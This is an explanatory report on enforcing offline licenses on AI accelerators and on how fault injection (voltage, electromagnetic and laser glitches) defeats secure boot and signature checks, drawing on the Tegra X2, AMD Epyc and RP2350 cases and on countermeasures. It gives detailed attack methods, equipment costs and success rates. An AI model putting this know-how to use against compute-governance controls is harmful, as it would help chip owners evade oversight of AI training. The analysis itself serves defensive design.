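# Fault injection, firmware exploits and physical tampering against license enforcement on AI chips

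## What must a chip do to enforce a license?

Offline licensing is a proposed way to control the use of AI chips. A chip works only while it holds a license, a small signed file that permits that particular chip to do a stated amount of work or run for a stated time. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner supplies a new license. The scheme is called "offline" because the chip needs no network connection; the owner can get the file by any route and load it by hand. The idea comes from two reports of January 2024, one by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers and one by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute. There is no public record of anyone running it on AI chips.

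The chips are AI accelerators, processors built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in training and running AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Its H100 belongs to a generation called Hopper, which was followed by Blackwell and then Rubin, the current one. The owners are mostly large companies, and a frontier developer may use more than 100,000 chips to train a model, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A government regulator, or several acting together, would issue the licenses. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argued against leaving the decision to the chipmaker, which has commercial reasons not to refuse its customers.

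A license is hard to enforce on a chip that sits in its owner's building, runs on the owner's power supply and is within reach of the owner's engineers. The user may be the attacker, but most work on chip security, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, aimed to protect users from other people.

### From power-on to running firmware

A license can restrict a chip's owner only if the owner cannot forge one, so the authority signs each license digitally. The authority holds a signing key, which is a very large secret number, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the signing key to compute a signature for the license file, a string of digits that depends on every bit of the file. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the file. Changing a single digit of the file makes the check fail, and as long as the signature scheme is sound, nobody without the signing key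 can produce a signature that passes.

Checking a signature requires only a public key, so an owner who reads out all of the license-checking code learns no secret. The chip must protect the integrity of the check, which means running the right code with the right public key and then acting on the result.

That has to be true from the moment the chip powers on. The chip first runs its boot ROM, code fixed in the silicon that nobody can patch after manufacture. The boot ROM and the hardware beneath it form the root of trust, which the chip relies on without checking because nothing runs earlier that could check it. The boot ROM loads the next piece of firmware (the low-level code that operates the device's components), checks the manufacturer's signature on it, and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece does the same for the next one, and so on. This sequence is called secure boot.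 It depends on the manufacturer's signing key, which is separate from the key that signs licenses.

However, a signature on firmware does not expire, so the chip still accepts a release that the manufacturer signed three years ago, even if it has bugs or predates the license check. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only increase. Each release carries a version number, and the chip rejects any release whose number is below the counter. The counter is commonly stored in fuses or antifuses, which are on-chip memory bits that the chip can write only once. Writing a bit breaks a tiny conductor in a fuse or creates a conducting path through an insulator in an antifuse. In the simplest layout, each step of the counter uses one bit, so 64 bits allow 64 steps over the chip's life. Fuses also hold identities and keys that the factory writes into each chip.

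The last function is attestation, a device's signed statement about its identity and the firmware it is running. During start-up the chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of firmware, and afterwards it signs the fingerprints with its own private key. A remote verifier compares them with the approved versions; Nvidia runs a service that does this for its GPUs. The chip must keep its key secret, because an owner who extracts it can produce false statements on any computer. Attestation does not stop a chip from running by itself, but a failed check gives an authority grounds for withholding the next license.

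### Petrie's firmware design

Petrie set out to design the simplest version of offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips already sold. Each license has three fields: the device's identity, a license number, and an allowance, which in his example is 10^15 clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip. Such chips typically run at one to two billion cycles a second, so 10^15 cycles last about six to twelve days.

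After secure boot the chip goes through these steps:

1. The firmware looks for a license in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.
2. It makes four checks. The device identity in the license must equal the chip's own. The license number must be higher than the highest one already used. The allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example). The signature must match the authority's public key.
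3. If there is no license, or a check fails, the chip reports an error and does no computing until it receives a valid license.
4. If everything passes, the chip records the license number as used and adds the allowance to a usage meter. Normal work begins.
5. The meter counts down with the clock. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

The order inside step 4 matters because if the chip recorded the license only at the end, an owner could cut the power just before then and use the same file again. The drawback of recording it earlier is that an ordinary shutdown forfeits any remaining allowance, because the meter loses its count when the power goes off.

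Storing the record of used licenses securely is harder than checking a license's signature. An owner can usually rewrite ordinary flash memory, and signing the record does not help much, because the owner can save an old signed copy and restore it later. Petrie prefers to store license numbers in fuses, as chips do with firmware versions, but supposes that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If a chip has 100 and each license uses one, a five-year life allows one license every 18 days, and every shutdown also uses up a license. Licenses that allow more use would save bits but weaken the authority's control, because a chip with a fresh license keeps running after the authority stops issuing them. Owners could also stockpile licenses to keep their chips running longer, so Petrie suggests that the authority ask for attestation that earlier licenses have gone into use.

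He also describes a version that needs no such memory. At each start, the chip generates a request containing random data, and the authority signs that request. An old reply won't work because its signature covers different random data. But every restart requires a reply from the authority, which is a burden for a data center with thousands of chips.

Clock cycles were chosen as the measure because the aim is only to switch a chip on or off. All AI chips can count them, they track running time closely, and a chip probably has several clocks whose readings it could compare to detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, including arithmetic operations, memory traffic, traffic between chips and energy, and suggest that metering several at once would make cheating harder. They also allow for a chip that falls back to reduced capacity instead of halting. Cross-checks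 are useful only if a mismatch penalizes the owner, and Petrie proposes that the chip discard the rest of the current license.

Petrie describes the licenses carefully but gives little detail about the meter and the halt. He says only that defenses against an attacker disabling the halt will depend on the implementation. This is reasonable because the details of the chips are not public, but it leaves open how to secure the parts of the scheme that cryptography cannot protect. He concedes that the system is open to physical attack without new hardware, but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and might be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. In 2024, he estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and a successor with the protections in hardware two to four years.

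Owners of chips already in use have to install the new firmware and advance the rollback counter, and they have little reason to do either. Petrie suggests compelling them by law, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

### What Nvidia documents for its chips

Petrie thought the H100 already had the hardware his design needs. He based this on a product brief for one version of the card, in which Nvidia describes secure boot with "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". A device that Nvidia calls the CEC checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU boot.

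In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia describes a root of trust on the GPU die, a key fused onto the GPU, and a secure boot that runs only firmware with Nvidia's signature. After the firmware loads, hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset. Nvidia also documents a mechanism that prevents unsigned firmware images from being written to its H100 servers. In an account of the H100's security, Nvidia lists "fault injection countermeasures" among the features it had added in earlier generations. Fault injection means disturbing a chip's power, clock or circuits for an instant so that it computes wrongly or skips an instruction. The account doesn't describe the countermeasures, so it is hard to give the claim much weight.

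The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, written for programmers of the open-source driver, is probably the fullest public account of the boot sequence. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, a dedicated security processor starts from an immutable boot ROM as soon as the power comes on, before the host computer is involved. The driver then sends it a message containing the location of the next piece of firmware, a hash (a short fingerprint) of that firmware, an RSA signature and the RSA public key to check it with. The security processor verifies and starts this firmware, which in turn verifies and starts the GPU's main control software. Because anyone can generate a key pair and send a signature with the matching public key, the chip must also compare the public key with something it already holds, presumably in ROM or fuses. The documentation doesn't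 describe that step.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tried to fill such gaps from outside Nvidia by intercepting the traffic between the company's driver and an H100 and comparing it with the company's patents. They report that the factory burns a unique device identity key into fuses, and that only one processor on the chip can read it. They could not determine which of two processors performs attestation, because an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents conflict. They also found that much of the chip's security machinery appears in Nvidia's publications only as boxes in diagrams.

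The H100's fused identity key, signed firmware, immutable first stage and attestation are documented, but its memory for used licenses is only inferred. Petrie reasoned that the H100 must have some secure, lasting memory because rollback protection needs it, but he acknowledged that nobody outside Nvidia knows how much is free. It is also unclear whether the rollback counter sits on the GPU die or in the CEC, which matters if the owner can access the connection between them. Nvidia permanently switches off faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs by programming fuses during diagnostics before a return, so these chips do have fuses that Nvidia can write after sale. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists going back from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported" in the GPU's secure mode, which could reflect a fuse or a policy. However, Gu and colleagues note that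 the GPU can keep the setting for that mode in a separate memory chip attached to it, and a license record stored there would be vulnerable to copying and restoring.

The meter and the halt are even more speculative. Modern GPUs already track many of the quantities a license might limit, but none of these documents describes a counter that stops the chip at a limit.

Blackwell is documented about as well as Hopper, since the white paper and the driver documentation cover both. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported that Rubin was in production in June 2026. Rubin has hardware-level attestation, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* groups it with the two older generations in this respect. Rubin probably also starts from the same kind of boot ROM, with the same kind of counter, but this is an inference.

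All these features serve what Nvidia calls confidential computing, which keeps a cloud customer's data safe from the company that runs the servers. It is the closest thing on the market to a defense against the person holding the chip, but Nertney and Mandakolathur place "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the package to probe the connections inside, which they say carries a high risk of destroying the chip. That risk deters someone who wants the data on one particular GPU, but an owner with ten thousand of them can ruin a few while learning. The H100 has also been validated under the US government standard FIPS 140-3, at Level 2 of four, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, while enclosures that erase their secrets when opened belong to the higher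 levels.

### The conditions for enforcement

Enforcement works only if all of the following hold together.

| What must hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The chip runs only current firmware that contains the license check | A fault lets unsigned code through; signed firmware has an exploitable bug; the owner loads an older signed release |
| Only the manufacturer can sign firmware | Someone steals the signing key, or an employee misuses it |
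| Only the authority can sign licenses | A thief or insider obtains the authority's key, or the signature scheme weakens |
| The public key in the chip is the authority's | The manufacturer signs new firmware containing a different key |
| Nobody can copy or change a chip's identity | One license serves thousands of chips |
| The chip keeps a lasting record of used licenses | The owner restores the memory to an earlier state |
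| The outcome of the check decides whether the chip runs | A fault at the moment of decision turns a "no" into a "yes" |
| The meter counts all the work | The owner tampers with the clock signal, or runs work by a path that skips the comparison |
| The halt stops the computing | The owner cuts or bypasses the circuit that carries it |
| The factory made the chip as designed | A hardware trojan, a hidden change to the circuit, disables the check |

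An attacker needs only one of these to fail, but some are more valuable to break than others. In Petrie's design, the license check, the authority's public key and the logic that reads the meter are all firmware, so an owner who gets different firmware to run removes all three at once. Some attacks are also class breaks, meaning that once found, they work on every unit of a product at little extra cost. A usable bug in signed firmware is the obvious example. Cutting a wire inside a chip, by contrast, has to be repeated on each chip. Petrie prioritizes cheap attacks that scale to thousands of chips, which seems right for a scheme meant to restrain large training runs.

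How strong the conditions must be also depends on the owner. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from Aarne and his co-authors, which runs from owners who spend little on attacks and fear discovery, through owners who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, to owners who spend heavily and do not care who finds out. Petrie recommends surprise inspections and tamper-evident packaging. These provide much of the protection against owners who fear discovery, but against owners who do not care, only the chip's own defenses remain.

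### Requiring several signatures

Theft of the authority's key is the failure with the best-known remedy, m-of-n authorization, under which a license is valid only if at least m of n named parties approve it. Each party keeps its own signing key, and the chip holds all n public keys and counts the valid signatures. Petrie mentions two thirds of the approved regulators as a possible threshold. With nine regulators, that means six signatures, so a thief would have to steal six keys, no single government could license its own favorites, and any four regulators could block a license by withholding approval. This protects the issuing of licenses, but the check still happens on one chip in the owner's hands and produces a single yes or no. An owner who can force a "yes" needs no signatures, and raising the threshold doesn't make that harder unless the designer also repeats the check in many places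 on the die. The threshold also doesn't bind the manufacturer, which can replace the firmware that counts the signatures using only its own signature.

### Licenses on Intel processors, and the Chip Security Act

Intel has sold something close to a chip license. Intel On Demand let buyers of certain fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors pay to switch on circuits already in the silicon, such as accelerators for encryption and for moving data. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), a set of changes an Intel engineer submitted to the Linux kernel, describes the process. Software first writes a key certificate into memory on the processor, then a signed token for the feature. According to Linux kernel documentation for the finished driver, hardware on the processor validates the token against the certificate and changes the processor's configuration, and the feature becomes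 fully active after a cold restart. Intel sold both one-time activation and metered use, and the processor can also report a meter certificate.

On Demand did not last, and customers objected to paying again for circuits they had already bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Intel archived the program's public code in November 2025 and has removed most of the documents from its website. The newer Xeon 6 processors do not offer the scheme, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. On Demand shows that a mass-produced server processor can store a signed license and validate it in hardware, which is more than Petrie's firmware version requires. It is weak evidence about attackers, because cheating would have unlocked only a few accelerators on a processor that worked without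 them, and the people in a position to cheat were businesses that buy from Intel regularly. An owner shut out of a whole AI accelerator would have far more to gain from breaking the license check.

The nearest thing to a legal mandate in the United States is the Chip Security Act, which concerns diversion, the smuggling of exported chips to countries that may not have them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips abroad that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site would also count, so the department could satisfy the requirement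 without changing any chip. Another option is location checks, in which a chip answers signals from servers at known places. These checks need a private key that the chip's owner cannot read, as attestation does, but nothing in these provisions makes a chip stop working for lack of a license.

In early December 2026 the Act was close to passage but was not law. In July lawmakers had moved to put it and two other export-control bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (compared in Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first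 time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire (2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the three bills, and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the measures in remarks his office released on December 6 (IANS, 2026, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*).

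## How can a momentary electrical fault defeat a signature check?

An owner who cannot forge a license can still try to make the chip accept an invalid one by using fault injection (also called glitching) during the check. In *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees for AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe what they consider the most common physical attack on secure boot, in which the attacker replaces the firmware, then drops the voltage just as the chip checks the signature. They raise it as a weakness of licensing by firmware update, which has to rely on the defenses already in the hardware.

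### Why logic fails when a signal is late

A digital chip works in steps set by its clock. At each tick, or clock edge, small storage cells called flip-flops take in the values at their inputs and hold them until the next edge. Between edges those values travel through logic gates that add, compare or select, and the results have to arrive at the next row of flip-flops and settle before the next edge. So a working chip needs

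clock period ≥ delay of the flip-flop + delay of the gates + settling time.

At 1.5 billion cycles a second, each clock cycle lasts about 0.67 billionths of a second. If a signal arrives later than that, the flip-flop holds an old or wrong value.

An attacker can break the inequality by lengthening the gate delays or shortening the clock period. A voltage drop lengthens the delays because a transistor passes less current at a lower voltage and takes longer to charge the wire it drives. An early clock edge shortens the period. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the two as one method because they produced identical faults in experiments. The survey also explains that the results are partly random because a flip-flop that catches its input halfway between 0 and 1 can settle at either value, like a ball on top of a hill that can roll down either side.

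The fault leaves the chip undamaged but running with one or more wrong values. If a wrong value is part of an instruction, the processor executes a different instruction, which often has the same effect as skipping the original. If the wrong value is the result of a comparison, a "no" can become a "yes". The voltage drop has to be large enough to change a value but not so large that it crashes the chip.

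### Voltage, clock, electromagnetic and laser faults

The methods differ mainly in how small an area they disturb. Liu and colleagues estimated the costs below from retail prices and published experiments.

| Method | What it disturbs | Equipment | Must the attacker open the package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Everything on one supply line | $50 to $600 | No |
| Clock | Everything that runs on that clock | $50 to $600 | No, but the clock signal must be within reach |
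| Electromagnetic pulse | A small region under a coil | $4,000 to over $10,000 | No |
| Laser | As little as a single bit | $500 to over $50,000 | Yes |

An electromagnetic pulse briefly disturbs the voltage in the wiring beneath the coil. Laser light creates a current directly in the silicon and can flip a chosen bit, but the attacker has to expose the die first, so *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) classes lasers as invasive or semi-invasive and the other three methods as non-invasive. Clock glitching is probably the least useful method against an AI accelerator, because large processors generate their fast clock inside the chip from a slower reference, so an attacker cannot easily insert one early clock edge.

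The cost of laser equipment used to be a barrier. *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that commercial laser stations cost up to $150,000, but that two hackers had plans for a machine costing about $500. Precision is harder to obtain. Liu and colleagues cite experiments that flipped individual bits, with some limitations, on chips with 45-nanometer features. Current accelerators have much smaller features, so the same spot of light covers many more transistors.

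The survey also gives sample success rates of 1.4% for voltage and clock glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and about 100% for lasers. Each rate comes from one experiment on its own target, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In Fraunhofer AISEC's *A Study on Hardware Attacks against Microcontrollers* (2023), written for Germany's federal cybersecurity office, electromagnetic pulses made a chip skip an instruction more than 90% of the time at the best positions.

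Software alone can cause some faults. Many processors let software adjust their voltage to save power, and several research groups used that interface on Intel processors to disturb code inside SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive programs. Patches blocked the software attacks, but another group then wired a small controller to the link between the processor and its voltage regulator and carried out the same kind of attack on patched machines. An accelerator's owner has both software and physical access, and a fault that software alone can cause would be far easier to repeat across a data center.

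### One skipped branch

A simple secure boot routine looks like this:

```
1  load firmware
2  ok = verify(firmware, signature, public_key)
3  if ok = 0, jump to line 5
4  run firmware            (never returns)
5  report error and halt
```

Suppose the owner has loaded altered firmware. Line 2 correctly finds that the signature does not match and sets `ok` to 0. Line 3 should then jump to the error. If a glitch makes the processor skip line 3, it goes on to line 4 and runs the altered firmware, so the attacker does not need to break any cryptography or learn a key.

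A license check has the same structure, however many signatures it requires. A fault in that check makes the chip accept one invalid license, and the chip will require another when the allowance runs out. A fault in the firmware check is more useful to the owner, who can then run firmware that never requires a license.

Protecting line 3 isn't enough, because faults can also disrupt the cryptographic arithmetic. Fraunhofer AISEC demonstrated this on MCUboot, an open-source secure boot program for microcontrollers. MCUboot's developers had hardened the branches around the signature check but not the RSA calculation. To verify an RSA signature *s*, a chip computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, where *e* and *n* make up the public key, and compares the result with the hash *h* of the firmware (leaving aside some padding). Finding an *s* that gives a chosen *h* requires the signing key. But the software computes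 the power in a loop, one bit of *e* at a time, and a fault that ends the loop after the first bit leaves *s*^1, which is *s*. The chip then checks only whether *s* = *h*, and anyone can compute *h*, so an attacker can use *h* as the signature. In Fraunhofer AISEC's demonstration, this attack succeeded in one attempt in three.

### How many attempts it takes

Most glitches fail, so the attacker needs to be able to try again quickly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, has to start over. The expected number of attempts *E* therefore satisfies *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

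If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1/1,000 and the attacker makes one attempt a second, the expected wait is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after about 3,000, or 50 minutes.

Suppose the designer adds a second check, and the attacker has to fault both in the same run. If the two faults are independent and each has probability 1/1,000, both succeed about once in a million runs, and the expected wait rises to about 11.6 days. A third such check would raise it to about 32 years. This multiplication is the main argument for repeating a check.

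A second check raises the expected number of runs to a million only if the two faults are independent. If the two copies of the check sit next to each other in the code, a single long glitch may cover both. Similar code also tends to fail under similar conditions, so a voltage and temperature that suit the first fault probably suit the second. If the second fault succeeds half the time when the first has, the expected number of runs falls to 2,000, which takes 33 minutes.

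The formula also assumes that the attacker already knows when to strike and how hard. Finding this out is a separate job that usually takes longer. *GlitchLab* (2026), which presents an automated search tool, describes an attacker who first looks for any fault with the desired effect and then for settings that reproduce it reliably. The tool's search methods don't need the target's source code or an earlier map of its weak points. Attackers who use electromagnetic or laser faults also have to find the right place to strike. In one experiment, Fraunhofer AISEC divided a seven-millimeter package into 4,900 positions and tried each one 40 times.

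### Nvidia's Tegra X2

A study of the Tegra X2, a 2016 Nvidia chip for cars and other embedded uses, shows most clearly how searching for a working glitch differs from repeating it. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked the small processor that starts the chip. They used a hobbyist-grade logic board and a transistor that briefly shorted the power supply.

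The researchers read the unprotected part of the boot ROM and found a loader that Nvidia used in the factory, which accepts code over a serial cable without any signature. Fuses disable this loader in chips that leave the factory, and the boot ROM reads those fuses at every start to decide whether to run it. The researchers targeted that branch rather than a signature check, and a fault there re-enabled the loader.

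At full resolution there were 8.6 million possible moments to inject the fault, and the researchers estimated that trying each one once would take 8.5 days. They then worked out that the branch had to come much earlier in the start-up than they had assumed, which cut a full pass to about eight minutes. The first two successes came roughly eight hours into the search. After they narrowed the timing around those, the attack always worked within ten seconds and usually within two. They used it to read out the whole boot ROM and the keys that decrypt the next stage of firmware.

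Nvidia reproduced the attack and told Bittner and colleagues that all newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. Software updates can't easily fix the vulnerability in the Tegra X2, so Nvidia suggested that device makers cover the board with tough epoxy and metal shielding. The researchers replied that an attacker could move the chip to their own board.

The choice of target is worrying for a licensing scheme because chips contain test and repair modes that the manufacturer switches off with fuses, and each mode adds another branch that bypasses the signature check. The researchers found this one with the help of leaked boot ROM source code from a related Tegra chip. That code already contained most of the standard software defenses against glitching, which the X2 lacked.

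### AMD's secure processor

The published case closest to an attack on an AI accelerator targeted AMD's Epyc server processors. Each contains a small security processor that starts first, from a boot ROM, and checks all later firmware. This security processor is the root of trust for a feature that encrypts cloud customers' data so that the company running the servers cannot read it. The threat is much the same as in licensing because the attacker is the person who holds the machine.

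The security processor loads a public key from an ordinary flash chip on the board. It compares the key's hash with a value in the boot ROM, then uses the key to check the firmware. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Krachenfels and their co-authors put their own public key in the flash chip, signed their own firmware to match, and caused a momentary electrical fault during the comparison so that the processor accepted the key. Once this worked, every later signature check passed without another fault, because the firmware matched the key. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which receive a public key from the driver, need a similar comparison.

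The equipment was a $30 microcontroller board and a $12 flash programmer. The board sent false commands to the regulator that supplies the security processor's voltage, checked for signs of success and reset the machine after each failure. Each attempt took 3.14 seconds, most of it spent waiting until the machine could be reset again. The researchers did not need to know how the boot ROM worked internally.

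With the timing narrowed down, they recorded these results. The last column is 1/*p* multiplied by 3.14 seconds.

| Processor generation | Successes and attempts | Success rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 36 in 18,309 | 0.197% | 27 minutes |
| Zen 2 | 6 in 3,467 | 0.173% | 30 minutes |
| Zen 3 | 6 in 4,653 | 0.129% | 41 minutes |

Buhren and Krachenfels report average waits of under an hour, from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3, which doesn't match the formula. They warn that the rates give no reliable worst case because successes were not spread evenly over time, which means *p* was not constant. Six successes are also too few to measure a rate precisely.

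The search took longer, but the first success came within six hours on each processor, after about half an hour of manual preparation. The study does not report whether settings found on one processor work on another of the same model, which would matter a lot to someone with thousands of processors.

The effect of a glitch like this lasts only until the next reset. But the microcontroller board fits inside a server case and, with small changes, could repeat the attack by itself at every start. The researchers also extracted the secrets from which each processor derives its attestation keys, and a reset does not undo that. On Zen 3, they could then compute valid keys for every possible firmware version. They concluded that remote attestation was broken on all three generations. An owner who did this to a licensed accelerator could run altered firmware while sending the authority signed statements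 that the firmware was unchanged.

AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement about the attack. No comparable attack on a server processor is known from 2025 or 2026, and none on an AI accelerator's secure boot is known from any year. The real-world cases Liu and colleagues listed in September 2025 involved smart meters, a Starlink terminal, the Nintendo Switch, car control units and cryptocurrency wallets. The lack of known attacks on accelerators is weak evidence that they are safe, because they are expensive to experiment on and no license has yet locked an owner out of one. But Nvidia lists fault injection countermeasures among the H100's features, so the AMD and Tegra results may make accelerators look easier to attack than they are.

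### The RP2350 hacking challenge

The best public test of such countermeasures was on a much simpler chip than an AI chip, the RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024. *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, a CCC conference talk, describes it as one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defenses against fault injection. The chip has glitch detectors, a "redundancy coprocessor" that double-checks values and inserts random delays, and boot code written to withstand faults.

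Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody did, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. *Security through transparency*, the company's January 2025 announcement of the results, describes four winning entries and a fifth attack by Hextree, a security firm hired to evaluate the chip. One entry read the secret out of the antifuses with laboratory instruments, and the other four attacks used faults.

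Aedan Cullen attacked the start-up step that reads security settings from the antifuses. To detect power faults, the chip reads a known "guard" value close to each critical setting, because a fault should corrupt both. Cullen cut the memory's power just after a guard read. The memory then kept returning the guard value in place of the real settings, and that value, read as settings, happened to turn debugging on. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that many chips copy settings from one-time memory during start-up and that this step is a common target. A licensing scheme that keeps its rollback counter or its record of used licenses in fuses would also have to protect those reads.

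Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to skip one instruction in the code that handles restart requests. The chip then started from an address he chose without checking any signature. The code that received the request had protection against faults, but it passed the request to a shared routine that had none. Muench said the work took several months and involved many dead ends.

Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the chip's package to reach the back of the die, then used a laser he had built himself on a limited budget. He fired it after the chip had loaded his unsigned firmware but before it computed the hash. The fault made the chip hash a genuine signed firmware image instead, which he had also supplied. That image passed the signature check, and the chip ran the unsigned firmware.

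Hextree used electromagnetic pulses to disturb two separate instructions in one run, which left part of the antifuse memory unlocked. Raspberry Pi says this double fault worked "with reasonable reliability".

The company lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults when the timing is uncertain, and how much a laser attack costs. It had settings that block Muench's and Hextree's attacks but disable some functions, and it could not stop Cullen's or Courdesses's attacks on chips already sold. The attackers later described their work in a joint paper, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), and their conference slides list two later silicon revisions that together fix all four flaws.

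The RP2350 is a simpler target than an accelerator. It is cheap and its documentation is public, so the attackers could study it closely and afford to ruin a few chips. Its defenses were also a first attempt. But the contest lasted less than five months and the top prize was $20,000, much less than the owner of a large cluster could spend.

### Glitch detectors

A glitch detector is a circuit that monitors the supply voltage or the clock and raises an alarm when either leaves its normal range. It detects only disturbances at its own position. The RP2350 has four, according to IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures Part 1*, and a laser or a small coil can disturb a region between them. Hextree found that even at the most sensitive setting, enough ordinary voltage glitches went undetected to make an attack feasible. Muench and colleagues explain that in their case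 the designers had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock, but the code under attack ran on a slower one.

Nvidia has patented a design in which circuits on one supply line monitor the voltage on another, so that a glitch does not disable the circuit meant to detect it. Buhren and Krachenfels, and Bittner and colleagues, call the design promising but warn that some shapes of glitch might cause a fault without triggering the detector. Buhren and Krachenfels doubt that encrypting the commands to the voltage regulator would help, because the owner can replace the regulator. Moving the regulator onto the chip would make voltage glitches harder to produce but would not stop electromagnetic ones.

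A chip's response to an alarm may matter as much as how many glitches it catches. The RP2350 resets, which ends only that attempt. A chip could instead disable itself permanently after ten alarms. If a glitch succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the detectors catch half of all attempts, the attacker would then have only about a 2% chance of succeeding before the tenth alarm. An owner could still sacrifice some chips to find a glitch that the detectors miss, and would also attack the alarm counter. False alarms caused by power disturbances would also count against honest owners. Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives as a design goal for this reason, and a detector sensitive enough to catch most glitches may not meet that goal in a data center where thousands of chips change their power draw together.

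### Repeated checks

The usual software defense is to do everything important twice and compare the results. Fraunhofer AISEC tested this against the MCUboot attack by modifying a compiler to duplicate each instruction, using a separate set of registers for the copy. The success rate fell from one in three attempts to six in more than 10,000, even though the researchers gave the attacker a perfect timing signal. If faults in the two copies were independent, the rate would have fallen only to one in nine. It fell much further because a single pulse could not easily hit both copies in the right way. In the six successes, the fault skipped at least 13 instructions in a row and landed at a point where the two sets of registers agreed. The researchers expect that adding checks on the order of execution would stop faults of this kind.

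At a success rate of six in 10,000, an attacker who makes one attempt a second will succeed in less than half an hour on average, so duplicating the signature check works only if something else limits the number or speed of attempts.

Verbauwhede (2021) points out in *Hardware Security Knowledge Area* that redundancy slows the chip down, because it performs its calculations several times. In the Fraunhofer AISEC test, the RSA arithmetic took 3.6 times as long, about 43 million clock cycles instead of 12 million. This hardly matters for a license check that runs once every few days, since a processor running at a billion cycles a second would need about 0.04 seconds. Verbauwhede also objects that repeated calculations give an eavesdropper more power measurements from which to work out a secret. That doesn't affect a license check, which uses only a public key, but it does affect attestation.

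The more serious limit is that repeating a check protects only the check. Courdesses's fault came before it and changed what the chip was checking, so a second comparison of the same hash would also have wrongly passed. Muench's fault was in a different routine.

### Random delays

A chip can wait for a random time before each sensitive step, so the attacker no longer knows when to trigger the glitch. If the step can fall at any of 100 equally likely moments and a glitch covers only one of them, the success probability drops by a factor of 100, and the 17-minute wait in the earlier example becomes about 28 hours. If an attack needs two faults and the chip adds a new random delay before each, the probability drops by a factor of 10,000.

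But the delay only helps while the attacker can't observe it. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with what it is doing, and Hextree found that measuring them revealed the RP2350's random delays. An attacker who can detect the end of the delay quickly enough can time the glitch from that point, and the wait falls back towards 17 minutes. Fraunhofer AISEC applied the same principle to MCUboot, using an oscilloscope that detected the RSA calculation from its emissions and triggered the pulse.

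### Error-resistant encodings

If a program stores "invalid" as 0 and "valid" as 1, one flipped bit turns a rejection into an approval. Designers can instead store the two answers as long bit patterns that differ in many positions, and treat any other pattern as an attack. A random fault is then very unlikely to produce the pattern for "valid". Parity bits and error-correcting codes protect data in memory in a similar way.

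Designers need to choose these patterns carefully. The RP2350's guard value was a reasonable constant for detecting errors, but it was disastrous when the chip read it as a setting. Encodings also protect only stored values, not the order in which the processor runs its instructions, so they don't help if a fault makes the processor skip the branch that acts on the answer.

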